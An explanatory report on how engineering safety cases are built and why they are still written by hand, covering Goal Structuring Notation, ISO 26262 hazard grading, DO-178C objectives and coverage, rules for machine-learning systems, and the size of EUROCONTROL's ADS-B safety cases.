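# Why safety cases are still written by hand, and what that costs

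## What is a safety case, and how is one built?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, warships, air traffic control and cars, usually because a law, a standard or a customer requires one before the system enters service. The broader term, assurance case, also covers arguments of this kind about security or reliability.

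A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that the engineers have to show to be true, such as "the pump stops when the tank is full". Evidence is the documents and results they rely on, such as test reports, failure analyses, inspection records and operating history. The argument explains why that evidence is good enough to support the claim. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) stresses two further points in the definition. Absolute safety is unattainable, so the engineers argue only that the remaining risk is tolerable. Almost any system is also dangerous in the wrong setting, so they have to specify the setting before they can argue that the system is safe. Kelly's example is a house brick, whose safety can't be argued without saying where and how it will be used.

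People also use the term for the document that sets out the argument. A company's report can be titled "Safety Case" and have all the usual headings, from scope and hazards to conclusions, without giving a compelling reason to think the system is safe.

The practice began in Britain. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) starts the history of safety cases with the accident at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, and *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the legal concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Rules for other major hazards followed the industrial accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. The loss of the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people, according to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators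 submit a safety case for every installation, and the resulting offshore regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Railways came under similar regulations in 1994, after the Clapham rail crash. *Safety and Assurance Cases*, by the consultancy Adelard, identifies the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-55 of 1997 as the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case. The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL adopted safety cases for its own programmes although its safety rules did not require them. *An implementation of GSN community standard* (Matsuno and Yamamoto, 2013) lists ISO 26262, the road vehicle safety standard, among those that require a safety case.

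In each industry, the change shifted the burden of proof to operators, who had to construct an argument that their systems were safe instead of showing it by meeting the regulator's prescriptive codes. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) quotes Lord Cullen's view that a company should write a safety case primarily to assure itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily to satisfy a regulator. Much of the work is manual partly because each argument has to fit one system in one place, whereas the same code can apply to every plant.

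### Goal Structuring Notation

Kelly found that most engineers wrote their safety arguments as ordinary prose, often badly. He reprints two sentences from a real industrial case whose argument is hard to follow because each sentence relies on a cross-reference to another document. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram notation meant to fix this. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study for Britain's national research assessment, lists Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace among the project's partners. GSN is currently defined by the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group, a group of users within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

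A GSN diagram consists of linked shapes called nodes. A goal (a rectangle) holds one claim. A strategy (a parallelogram) describes how the author has divided a claim into smaller ones. A solution (a circle) points to an item of evidence. Three other kinds of node hold context, assumptions (statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported) and justifications (reasons for a choice). Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of". The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

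An electronic brake controller is the computer that operates a car's brakes. One hazard is that it brakes the car without a command. A small argument about that hazard could have these ten nodes.

| Node | Kind | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The controller does not brake the car without a request | (top) |
| C1 | Context | "Request" means a signal from the pedal or from the emergency braking function | G1 |
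| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each identified cause of unrequested braking | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The hazard analysis found every credible cause | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | A faulty pedal sensor does not cause braking | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | The software issues no brake command without a request | S1 |
| G4 | Goal | No single electronic fault opens a brake valve | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Fault-injection test report, section 4 | G2 |
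| Sn2 | Solution | Software verification report, section 6 | G3 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Failure modes and effects analysis of the circuit board | G4 |

According to this diagram, G1 is true if G2, G3 and G4 are all true and A1 holds. The strategy S1 explains why there are three lower claims, though the claims would still connect without it. Without the context node C1, a car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian might count as a violation of G1. A1 is the weak spot, because if the engineers overlooked a cause, such as water in a connector, all three lower claims could be true and G1 still false. The diagram makes it easier to find where to object, but the working group itself stresses that putting an argument into GSN does nothing to make it true.

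### Producing evidence and writing the argument

Producing Sn1 and showing that it supports G2 are different jobs. To produce Sn1, a test engineer connects the controller to a rig, feeds it false pedal signals, measures the brake pressure and writes a report. This takes rig time, equipment and staff hours, but a manufacturer would do much of this work even without a safety case, because standards such as ISO 26262, or DO-178C for airborne software, call for extensive testing.

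To link Sn1 to G2, someone has to read the report and decide what it shows. They have to check whether the tests included both pedal sensors failing together, whether the engineer tested the software version that will go into the car, and whether results from a warm laboratory support a claim about a car in January. Making the argument takes the work of answering these questions and writing the answers down so that a stranger can check them. The working group recommends placing a further claim directly above each solution to state exactly what the evidence establishes, for instance "brake pressure stayed at zero in every injected fault". A reviewer can then examine separately whether the report supports that claim and whether the claim is enough to support G2.

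Projects often produce plenty of evidence but too little argument. Kelly, drawing on his own reviews and on conversations with people who accept safety cases, describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into a hazard) and hardly a word on how they relate to the safety objectives. EUROCONTROL complains of safety cases that state an argument and then point to a mass of information as support. The working group calls this problem "evidence without argument". The three separate sources agree, but they report practitioners' impressions, not counts.

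A safety case also needs evidence that its other evidence can be trusted. EUROCONTROL calls this backing evidence, as distinct from direct evidence, which concerns the product. For the brake controller, the pressure readings are direct evidence, while the rig's calibration record and the tester's qualifications are backing evidence. A single test can therefore add several documents to the case, and someone has to write a link for each.

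### The steps, and who does them

The developer's safety engineers and designers start by going through the early design to identify hazards. In *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, Kelly, Bate and colleagues describe doing this for software using a diagram of its main data flows, then rating each hazard by severity and likelihood. The manual work is mostly a meeting in which people who know the system imagine how it could fail and someone enters the failures in a hazard log. The later steps all depend on this log. EUROCONTROL points out that safety requirements can meet every target and still be insufficient if the hazard assessment behind them was incomplete.

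The engineers then turn hazards into safety requirements, often with numbers. Kelly and colleagues work through the example of a computer platform for controlling an aircraft engine. The limit for losing an aircraft through engine failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours, and the control system is allowed a tenth of that, or one failure in a million hours. The manual work is deciding how to divide the limit and defending that decision. Numbers do not cover everything, and EUROCONTROL warns that a system that never fails but has the wrong functions is "reliably unsafe".

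Now a safety engineer states the claims and chooses how to divide them. Kelly's method, which the working group adopts, has six steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Define its terms and setting.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. Record what that strategy depends on.
5. Write the smaller claims that follow from it, and return to step 1 for each.
6. Where a claim is simple enough, attach evidence.

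The working group's running example is a factory press. The claim that the press is acceptably safe has two strands of support, one covering each operating hazard and the other each applicable regulation. For the hazard of hands getting caught in the drive machinery, one claim is that a safety cage surrounds the belts. This rests on a claim about the design, which is supported by an inspection report. Another claim, that the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage, still needs more explanation before evidence can settle it.

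For a car braking system, Kelly sketches three strands instead: the design deals with the hazards, it complies with the standards, and it improves on existing brakes. The notation doesn't dictate the choice, so the engineer picks the division that a sceptical reader is likely to accept, then writes every claim as a sentence that can only be true or false. Denney and Pai were building a tool for this work at NASA when they wrote *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, which found that existing software largely left the work to people. Engineers still had to specify the reasoning themselves, and they reused argument patterns (templates with blanks for the details of a system) by copying and pasting them.

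Test engineers and analysts supply the evidence, and the safety engineer finds the passage in each report that bears on the claim. The MOD, Britain's defence ministry, also accepts historical and judgemental information, while EUROCONTROL would use expert opinion only where objective evidence is unavailable and the expert's credentials are on file. When the evidence doesn't fully support a claim and no more is available, the engineer must weaken the claim, then work back up the diagram and check each claim that depended on it. If the brake tests covered only one sensor failing at a time, the engineer must limit G2 to that case and may have to narrow G1 too.

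Some projects start with finished analyses but no argument. The engineer then builds the argument upwards from the evidence, working out what each report demonstrates. The working group recommends this approach only to people with experience of GSN because it considers it difficult.

While building the safety case, the engineer records assumptions, unresolved issues and limits on how operators may use the system. The assumptions typically concern things outside the developer's control, and EUROCONTROL expects the engineer to show that each is valid or at least reasonable. Before that, a person has to notice that the argument depends on the assumption.

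Review follows, ideally several times during a project. Colleagues outside the writing team can do a first round, and an independent assessor does the formal one. The working group sets out four passes, in which the reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that its parts connect properly, asks whether the author has said enough to permit a judgement, and tries to defeat the argument. Each pass needs more knowledge of the field than the last, and a failure early on can make it pointless to continue. Reviewers often get stuck on the first pass, digging the argument out of the documents, which the working group calls "industrial archaeology". Objections from the final pass can be recorded in the diagram as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim.

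Who gives final approval depends on the industry. Hudson (1994), in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, explains that offshore operators write the case and HSE approves it, and that running an installation without an approved case would become an offence after November 1995. In the air traffic arrangement EUROCONTROL describes, safety practitioners write the case, safety department staff review it, and programme managers or heads of control units approve it before any approval by a regulator. Denney and Pai note that road vehicles do not go through regulatory certification as civil aircraft do; the manufacturer qualifies the vehicle against the standard. The last person to judge the brake controller's case is therefore more likely to be an assessor or a customer than a government official.

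A safety case still needs work after it is approved. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, name three things that can call a case into question during a system's life: new regulatory requirements, additional safety evidence and changes to the design. After any of these, someone has to trace which claims are affected.

### Stages of a safety case

Most projects go through these steps more than once. The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-55 asked for three issues of the software safety case: a preliminary one after the requirements review, an interim one after the initial design and early validation, and an operational one, with complete evidence, just before service. Denney and Pai use four stages. Their intermediate case corresponds roughly to the ministry's interim one, an implementation case precedes deployment, and engineers keep updating the operational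 case while the system runs. "Operational safety case" can thus mean either a document that is ready before service begins or one that changes for years afterwards. Some projects add their own milestones, as at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the builders presented safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power and before exporting it to the grid.

A preliminary safety case contains little evidence because it is usually written before there is a detailed design to analyse or test. It sets out the scope, the main hazards, the applicable standards, the planned line of argument and the evidence the developer expects to collect. For the engine controller, Kelly and colleagues planned to support the claim about correct timing with engine simulations, engine trials, static timing analysis and the record of a common set of timing requirements, which had been used safely for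 more than ten million hours on similar engines. Submitting this plan early lets the regulator object to the approach before the developer has spent money on it.

Kelly illustrates what can happen otherwise with the Alpha Reduction Plant at the Sellafield nuclear site, as described by the engineer R. J. Cullen (not the judge of the Piper Alpha inquiry). The designers had a firm proposal before the safety department saw it, and its hazards were too serious for a convincing safety case. They redesigned the plant, again left the safety case until afterwards, and ran into further significant problems. Only the third redesign, which made the safety case part of the design requirements, produced an acceptable plant. Kelly says few practitioners are willing to publicise such failures, so it is hard to know how often they happen.

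## What evidence do ISO 26262 and DO-178C demand?

ISO 26262 and DO-178C both grade a system by the harm its failure could cause, and the grade determines how much evidence the developer must produce. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, also requires the developer to combine this evidence in a safety case. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, mainly lists objectives without stating the argument behind them.

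### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Under the current edition (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2018), the developer first describes the system, called an item, including its functions, interfaces, surroundings and known hazards. Engineers then do a hazard analysis and risk assessment, rating every hazardous event on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists the classes on each scale.

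| Scale | What it rates | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the event could injure people | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure is dangerous | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or other people at risk could avoid the harm | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable |

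Another table in the standard turns each combination into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. An event in the lowest class on any scale gets no ASIL. For the rest, adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower falls under "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. Of the 36 combinations, 18 fall under quality management and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, produces ASIL D.

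The brake controller's hazard was braking without a request. If it braked fully on a motorway, the analysts might choose S3 because a lorry close behind could kill the occupants, E4 because cars are so often on fast roads, and C3 because the driver can't release the brakes and the lorry driver has no time to react. These ratings add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D. If the analysts decided that most following drivers would manage to stop and chose C2, the total would drop to 9 and the hazard to ASIL C, which places lighter demands on all later work. The grade therefore depends on a judgement about human behaviour, which the developer has to validate later in the project.

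ISO 26262 also prohibits developers from counting the same protection outside the item twice. If analysts lower a rating because the car's separate stability control would reduce the harm, designers can't count stability control again as a risk reduction in their safety concept.

The engineers write a safety goal for the hazard, here "the controller does not brake the car without a request", and give it the hazard's ASIL. Requirements derived from the goal inherit that ASIL unless the engineers split a requirement between independent parts of the design, under rules that allow each part a lower ASIL.

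### What the grade changes

Most requirements in ISO 26262 apply at every ASIL, but the methods for meeting them vary. Tables list methods and mark each one "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation either way) for each ASIL. For testing small units of software, one table lists three measures of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), is marked "+" at ASIL A to C and "++" at ASIL D.

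The marks leave room for choice. A developer may replace even a highly recommended method with one that isn't in the table, but has to write a rationale showing that the substitute meets the requirement. A developer who skips a requirement has to show that it doesn't apply to the project, or justify the omission in a rationale that someone else evaluates. Departing from the standard therefore adds paperwork, in the form of argument rather than test data.

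The ASIL also sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers usually support this figure with failure-rate data and calculation, because no test programme runs long enough to measure it.

Finally, the grade determines who checks the work. ISO 26262 has three kinds of check, which it calls confirmation measures. Confirmation reviews examine key documents, a functional safety audit examines how the project carried out its processes, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the item has achieved functional safety. At ASIL D, the people who do these checks must be independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority.

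### Work products and the safety case

ISO 26262 defines work products as the results of safety activities, and later phases can't start without many of them. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers the concept phase, divides this shortest part of development into three stages: the item definition, the hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the functional safety concept, which allocates the first safety requirements to parts of the design. The developer must document each stage and verify the last two in reports, producing five work products before anyone has specified a circuit or a line of code.

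The safety case requirement is in Part 2 of ISO 26262, on management, just before the clauses on confirmation measures. Armengaud (2014), in *Automated Safety Case Compilation for Product-based Argumentation*, quotes the first edition's definition: an "argument that the safety requirements for an item are complete" and that evidence compiled from the work products satisfies them. That edition had reviewers confirm that the work products cited in the safety case are traceable to one another, don't contradict one another, and leave no open issue that could violate a safety goal. All three criteria concern the state of the documents, so a reviewer could confirm them without asking whether the argument would persuade a sceptic. The 2018 edition reoriented the confirmation measures towards objectives. After the checks, a manager considers the results and formally decides whether to release the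 item for production.

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, is still current, but its replacement is well advanced. The revision of Part 2 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, so voting will run into January 2027. The certification company UL did not expect publication before 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed an update (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). Like the 2018 text, the draft exempts systems already in production or development when the new edition appears, so engineers will be maintaining evidence written to the older rules for years.

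### DO-178C's levels and objectives

The American standards body RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The International Federation of Airworthiness calls DO-178C the primary standard that the American and European aviation authorities use to approve airborne software.

The grade is a software level from A to E, set by the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. The people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system assign it, outside the DO-178C process. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) points out that a mistake at that stage undermines everything after it. Software wrongly placed at Level D is more likely to keep a critical error, while software wrongly placed at Level A wastes money and staff.

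Each level has a set of objectives, which are conditions the applicant must show to be true. Engineers usually quote these totals:

| Software level | Worst effect of faulty software | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Holloway and Graydon's breakdown of the differences between levels matches the totals. Level B adds seven objectives to Level C's 62, bringing the total to 69. Three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether the developers can verify the design and code, and one concerns test coverage. Level A adds two more, for a total of 71. One requires MC/DC, and the other requires the developer to verify any machine code that doesn't trace back to the source code. The counts of objectives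 requiring independence also match. Level C requires independence for its five quality assurance objectives, and Level B extends it to ten verification objectives and three coverage objectives, for a total of 18.

The step from Level D to Level C is by far the largest, adding 36 objectives. At Level D the evidence links the software's high-level requirements directly to the finished program. At Level C the developer must also verify the low-level requirements, software architecture and source code in between.

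DO-178C defines independence more narrowly than ISO 26262 does. For most verification objectives, it means that someone other than an item's author checks it. That person may work alongside the author, and a tool can do the check instead.

These numbers are small because each objective covers a whole class of work. "Source Code complies with low-level requirements" is one objective, but satisfying it means comparing every piece of code with the requirements it implements. A program with 5,000 low-level requirements has the same number of objectives as a program with 50 at the same level, but needs far more evidence.

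The evidence goes into the software life-cycle data, for which DO-178C describes 22 kinds of data item. The slides of *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* group together five of these, the plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Others include the standards for writing requirements and code, the requirements themselves, the source code, the test cases and procedures, the verification results, the trace data, problem reports and a closing summary. The applicant sends the certification authority at least the certification plan, an index of the software's configuration and the closing summary. The rest stays with the developer, where the authority's specialists can inspect it.

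### Structural coverage

DO-178C requires developers to write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests exercise. If the tests don't reach some code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests run every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds MC/DC, in which the tests also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

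Suppose the brake controller were aircraft software and contained this decision: apply the brakes if the driver is pressing the pedal and the two pedal sensors agree, or if the emergency braking function requests it. The decision has three conditions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of inputs, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Pedal pressed | Sensors agree | Emergency request | Brakes applied |
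|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pedal, and the outcome changes, so the pedal affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the sensors, and tests 3 and 4 for the emergency request. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2 here, which would leave the emergency request untested.

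Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a fault. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place, so that the code brakes if the pedal is pressed and either the sensors agree or there is an emergency request. All four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, but the car doesn't brake on an emergency request when the driver's foot is off the pedal. Replacing test 4 with one in which the pedal is not pressed, the sensors agree and the emergency function requests braking also gives full MC/DC on the correct code, and it exposes the fault. A tester working from the requirement "brake on an emergency request, whatever the pedal is doing" would probably have included that test. The coverage figure doesn't show whether the tester read the requirement that way, so a reviewer has to look at the tests.

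### The argument DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C does not require a safety case, although people sometimes treat compliance with it as a kind of safety case. In an introduction to assurance cases, SRI, a research institute in California, explains that standards of this type essentially specify the evidence, and that the main novelty of an assurance case is its explicit argument. An applicant who satisfies all 71 objectives has shown that the evidence exists, but does not have to explain why meeting them makes the software acceptably safe.

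In 2012 America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA agreed to find out what that explanation would look like. Holloway and Graydon, at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote out the argument they found implicit in DO-178C, level by level, in a notation close to GSN. They used the document's own words where possible, guessed as little as possible about its reasons, and finished writing out the argument before judging it. An earlier project at the MITRE Corporation had diagrammed the previous version of DO-178 chapter by chapter, while Holloway and Graydon were looking for the reasoning behind the chapters.

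At Level D the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It is supported by two other claims, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements allocated to the software and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Each of these rests on smaller claims and finally on data items. For example, to show that the high-level requirements are sound, the developer shows that they are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and trace to them. The verification results contain the evidence for all of this.

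Holloway and Graydon found no reason in DO-178C or its official supporting document why those three properties should be enough, so they had to write a step that amounts to "these are sufficient for Level D". The same gap recurs throughout the argument. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale, but its members, who generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this helps explain why applicants report different treatment from different assessors.

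Holloway and Graydon's other main finding is that the argument depends on a separate safety process. Its top-level claims are all about correctness but its conclusion is about safety, so the inference holds only if that process has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. When the process fails, DO-178C helps the developer implement bad requirements correctly, producing the "reliably unsafe" system that EUROCONTROL warned of. Holloway and Graydon think some critics of DO-178C have overlooked this dependence because it is hard to see in the text.

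Holloway and Graydon describe their reconstruction as one possible case and not necessarily the best. Several people have checked it, including the FAA's former chief scientist for software, and nobody raised strong doubts about its accuracy when the two presented it at conferences. The case is abstract, and although they found the main argument generally adequate, they concluded that nobody can judge the supporting arguments without data from an actual product.

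The University of York study *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid, 2013) compares how a developer would justify the software of an aircraft's wheel braking system with an assurance case and by following prescriptive guidelines. It concludes that the approaches complement each other. The guidelines determine which evidence to collect, and the argument explains how that evidence supports the safety of the particular system, so the argument is worth writing even when a developer has followed the guidelines in full.

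An explicit argument also helps when a developer wants to depart from the usual methods. Holloway and Graydon describe earlier work by York and the British defence company QinetiQ on whether formal proof (mathematical proof that a program has a stated property) could replace some testing. The researchers first had to work out what the testing was meant to establish. Their results went to the group that wrote DO-178C's supplement on formal methods.

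### The evidence behind one brake requirement

ISO 26262 requires both the evidence and the argument. For the brake controller, both accumulate along the chain that leads to a single ASIL D software requirement, such as "the software discards the pedal reading when the two pedal sensors disagree". Armengaud, an engineer at the Austrian automotive company AVL, describes this kind of chain as running from a malfunction to a hazard and a safety goal, then through functional and technical safety requirements to the requirements for software and hardware. Each level has test cases. Engineers usually test software requirements on individual components, technical requirements on the complete control unit with simulated surroundings, and safety goals in the vehicle.

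A lean project might create ten artefacts for this requirement alone.

| Artefact | What it records | What it must link to |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirement | The sentence above, with its ASIL | The technical requirement above it, and the software component that implements it |
| Safety analysis entry | What happens if one sensor sticks at a high reading | The software requirement |
| Unit design | How the software compares the two signals | The software requirement |
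| Source code | The function that does the comparison | The unit design |
| Unit test specification | Inputs and expected outputs, including those for MC/DC | The software requirement |
| Unit test result | Pass or fail, with the coverage achieved | The test specification, and the version of the code |
| Integration test specification | The sensor faults to inject on the rig | The software requirement |
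| Integration test result | The brake pressure measured | The test specification |
| Requirement review record | Reviewers' objections and the answers to them | The software requirement |
| Design and code review record | The same for the implementation | The source code |

That makes ten artefacts and twelve links. As an illustration, a controller with 1,000 such requirements would have about 10,000 artefacts and 12,000 links. The hazard analysis, technical requirements and architecture would add only hundreds more items, because many software requirements share them. The hardware has its own set of artefacts. Real projects differ widely, because one test can cover several requirements and a difficult requirement can need dozens of tests.

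Most of the links record only that two things are related, so someone still has to write the argument. That includes asking whether discarding the pedal reading creates a new hazard by leaving the driver without normal braking. Armengaud's list of points for reviewers covers both the links (whether every safety requirement has a test case) and the argument (whether the test case is appropriate). When the code changes, someone also has to work out which links still hold.

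### Why the evidence is so varied

The 10,000 artefacts come from different disciplines, so the work is less repetitive than it would be if they were all test reports in one format. Probability calculations support the claim about hardware failures, tests support the claim about the sensor software, and trials with people support the claim that a driver could control the car. An engineer may simulate situations that are too dangerous to stage, such as sudden braking in front of a lorry. Reviews produce signed records of reviewers' opinions. ISO 26262 also calls for organisations to manage staff competence and run a quality management system, so the backing evidence includes training records and quality certificates.

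A car maker may buy a controller from one company, which buys its microchip from a second and its operating software from a third. Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers how these companies divide the development between them. It also covers arguments from a product's record in use, which rest on field data collected for other purposes, and the reuse of existing software components. Armengaud counts distributed development among the main difficulties in compiling a safety case, because each team knows only part of the system.

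The same variety appears in aviation. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) built part of a preliminary safety case for Swift, an unmanned aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their material included hazard lists, a failure analysis, formal proofs about the flight software, a manual inspection of a library function, tables of controller settings and NASA's own safety regulations. A proof about the software that moves the wing's control surfaces can be exact, but it doesn't show whether the settings in the table suit the real aircraft, so the argument also needs an engineer's knowledge of flight to connect the two.

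Changing the kind of evidence can also increase the amount. DO-178C's supplement on model-based development lets developers check whether requirements are accurate and consistent by simulating a model, whereas the core document relies on review and analysis. In Holloway and Graydon's diagram of that option, three claims are added beneath an existing one: that the simulation cases, procedures, and results are each correct. Whether to trust the output of software tools that produce or check evidence is a similar question, and DO-178C has a separate companion document on how to qualify those tools.

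### Rules for automated and machine-learning systems

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and expressly excludes how well a system performs when nothing has failed. It therefore doesn't cover a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. Machine learning also weakens the evidence that DO-178C depends on. No line of code in a neural network corresponds to the requirement "recognise a pedestrian", so a trace link has nothing to point to. The code that runs the network is mostly long sequences of multiplications and additions with few decisions, so a handful of tests can reach full structural coverage while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

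UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and revised since, centres on the safety case. It lists the topics that the developer's argument must address and requires an independent assessor to check the result, but it sets no minimum number of test miles and prescribes no particular technique. Developers therefore have more freedom than under ISO 26262's method tables, and they spend less effort following a list and more writing and defending claims.

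ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the automotive approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster and with less consensus than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer builds an assurance argument for the AI system and sets requirements for the training and test data. For the camera system, this means new kinds of artefacts that show, for example, which clothes, weather and lighting the training images include, and why that range is wide enough.

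Governments have also been moving towards safety cases for automated cars. In January 2026 a United Nations working party agreed on a draft global regulation for automated driving systems, which the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on that June. The draft calls for a safety case from the manufacturer, an audit of its safety management system, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road.

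Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires ministers to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed conditions for authorising a vehicle to later regulations. The Law Commissions, the advisory bodies whose review led to the Act, had recommended that developers submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation. The government has planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

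In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. To make up for the evidence lost when a product uses a neural network, the standard has to set objectives for data, for training and for turning a trained model into software on an aircraft computer. DO-178C can still apply to that software, but the developer will need the additional evidence to show that the model it runs is the right one.

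## How large does a safety case become? The airport surveillance example

Research papers on safety cases cite two page counts, 200 and 500. The first is for a preliminary safety case that EUROCONTROL issued in November 2011. It covers the use of Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), by which aircraft broadcast their own position to controllers and other aircraft, to track traffic on runways and taxiways. In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside put its length at about 200 pages and expected the total to grow once the interim and operational cases existed. They offered it as "an anecdotal example" of why engineers find large safety cases hard to write, understand and maintain. This report relies on their paper for the figure.

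*I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) repeats the figure without citing a source and drops the qualifiers "about" and "anecdotal". It uses the example to support the claim that writing safety cases by hand is expensive, error-prone and labour-intensive. Both papers therefore give the same estimate of one document.

*GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues, 2023) states that safety cases often exceed 500 pages. This figure has a weaker basis than the 200 pages, which is the length of an identifiable document. The paper names no case of more than 500 pages and cites a single earlier publication for the claim, the same one it cites for the tedium of writing safety cases by hand. Showing that cases are often this long would require a sample of them.

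EUROCONTROL wrote the airport case as one of a series. International Airport Review reported plans for EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission to review six ADS-B applications, including airport surfaces. The commission had already given the first case, for areas without radar, a positive review in early 2009. That case is public, so anyone can check its length and contents.

### A 142-page case for areas without radar

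Over remote land, around oil platforms and near small islands, traffic is often too light to pay for a radar. Controllers there rely on positions that pilots report by radio, and keep aircraft farther apart than they would with radar. EUROCONTROL wanted them to use ADS-B instead and to apply radar spacings, which are 5 nautical miles en route and 3 near airports. *Preliminary Safety Case for Enhanced Air Traffic Services in Non-Radar Areas* (Caligaris, 2008) sets out the safety argument for this in 142 pages.

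The top claim is that using ADS-B in these areas is acceptably safe. Caligaris defines this as an accident risk that is no higher than with radar, stays within an appropriate share of the safety target for air traffic management as a whole, and is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument relies mainly on the radar comparison when the system is working and on the numerical target when something fails. The radar comparison is imperfect because nobody had assessed radar under ESARR 4, EUROCONTROL's rule on risk assessment. Caligaris therefore assumes only that radar control is "tolerably safe", based on years of experience.

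Four claims support the top one: the specification is safe, each provider has implemented it correctly, the changeover will be safe, and monitoring will continue to show that the system is safe in service. The document develops only the part of the specification claim that applies in every country, which has seven branches.

| Branch | Claim | Smaller claims beneath it | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
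| 1 | ADS-B surveillance is intrinsically safe when it works normally | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | The system design is complete | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | The design works correctly and coherently in expected conditions | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | The design withstands abnormal events outside the system | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | The design sufficiently reduces all risks from failures inside the system | 5 | 32 |
| 6 | The requirements are realistic | 0 | 1 |
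| 7 | Competent people used suitable methods | 0 | 2 |

The seven branches take up 84 pages. The other 58 hold the front matter, the introduction, the upper levels of the argument, a consolidated list of assumptions, the references and five annexes.

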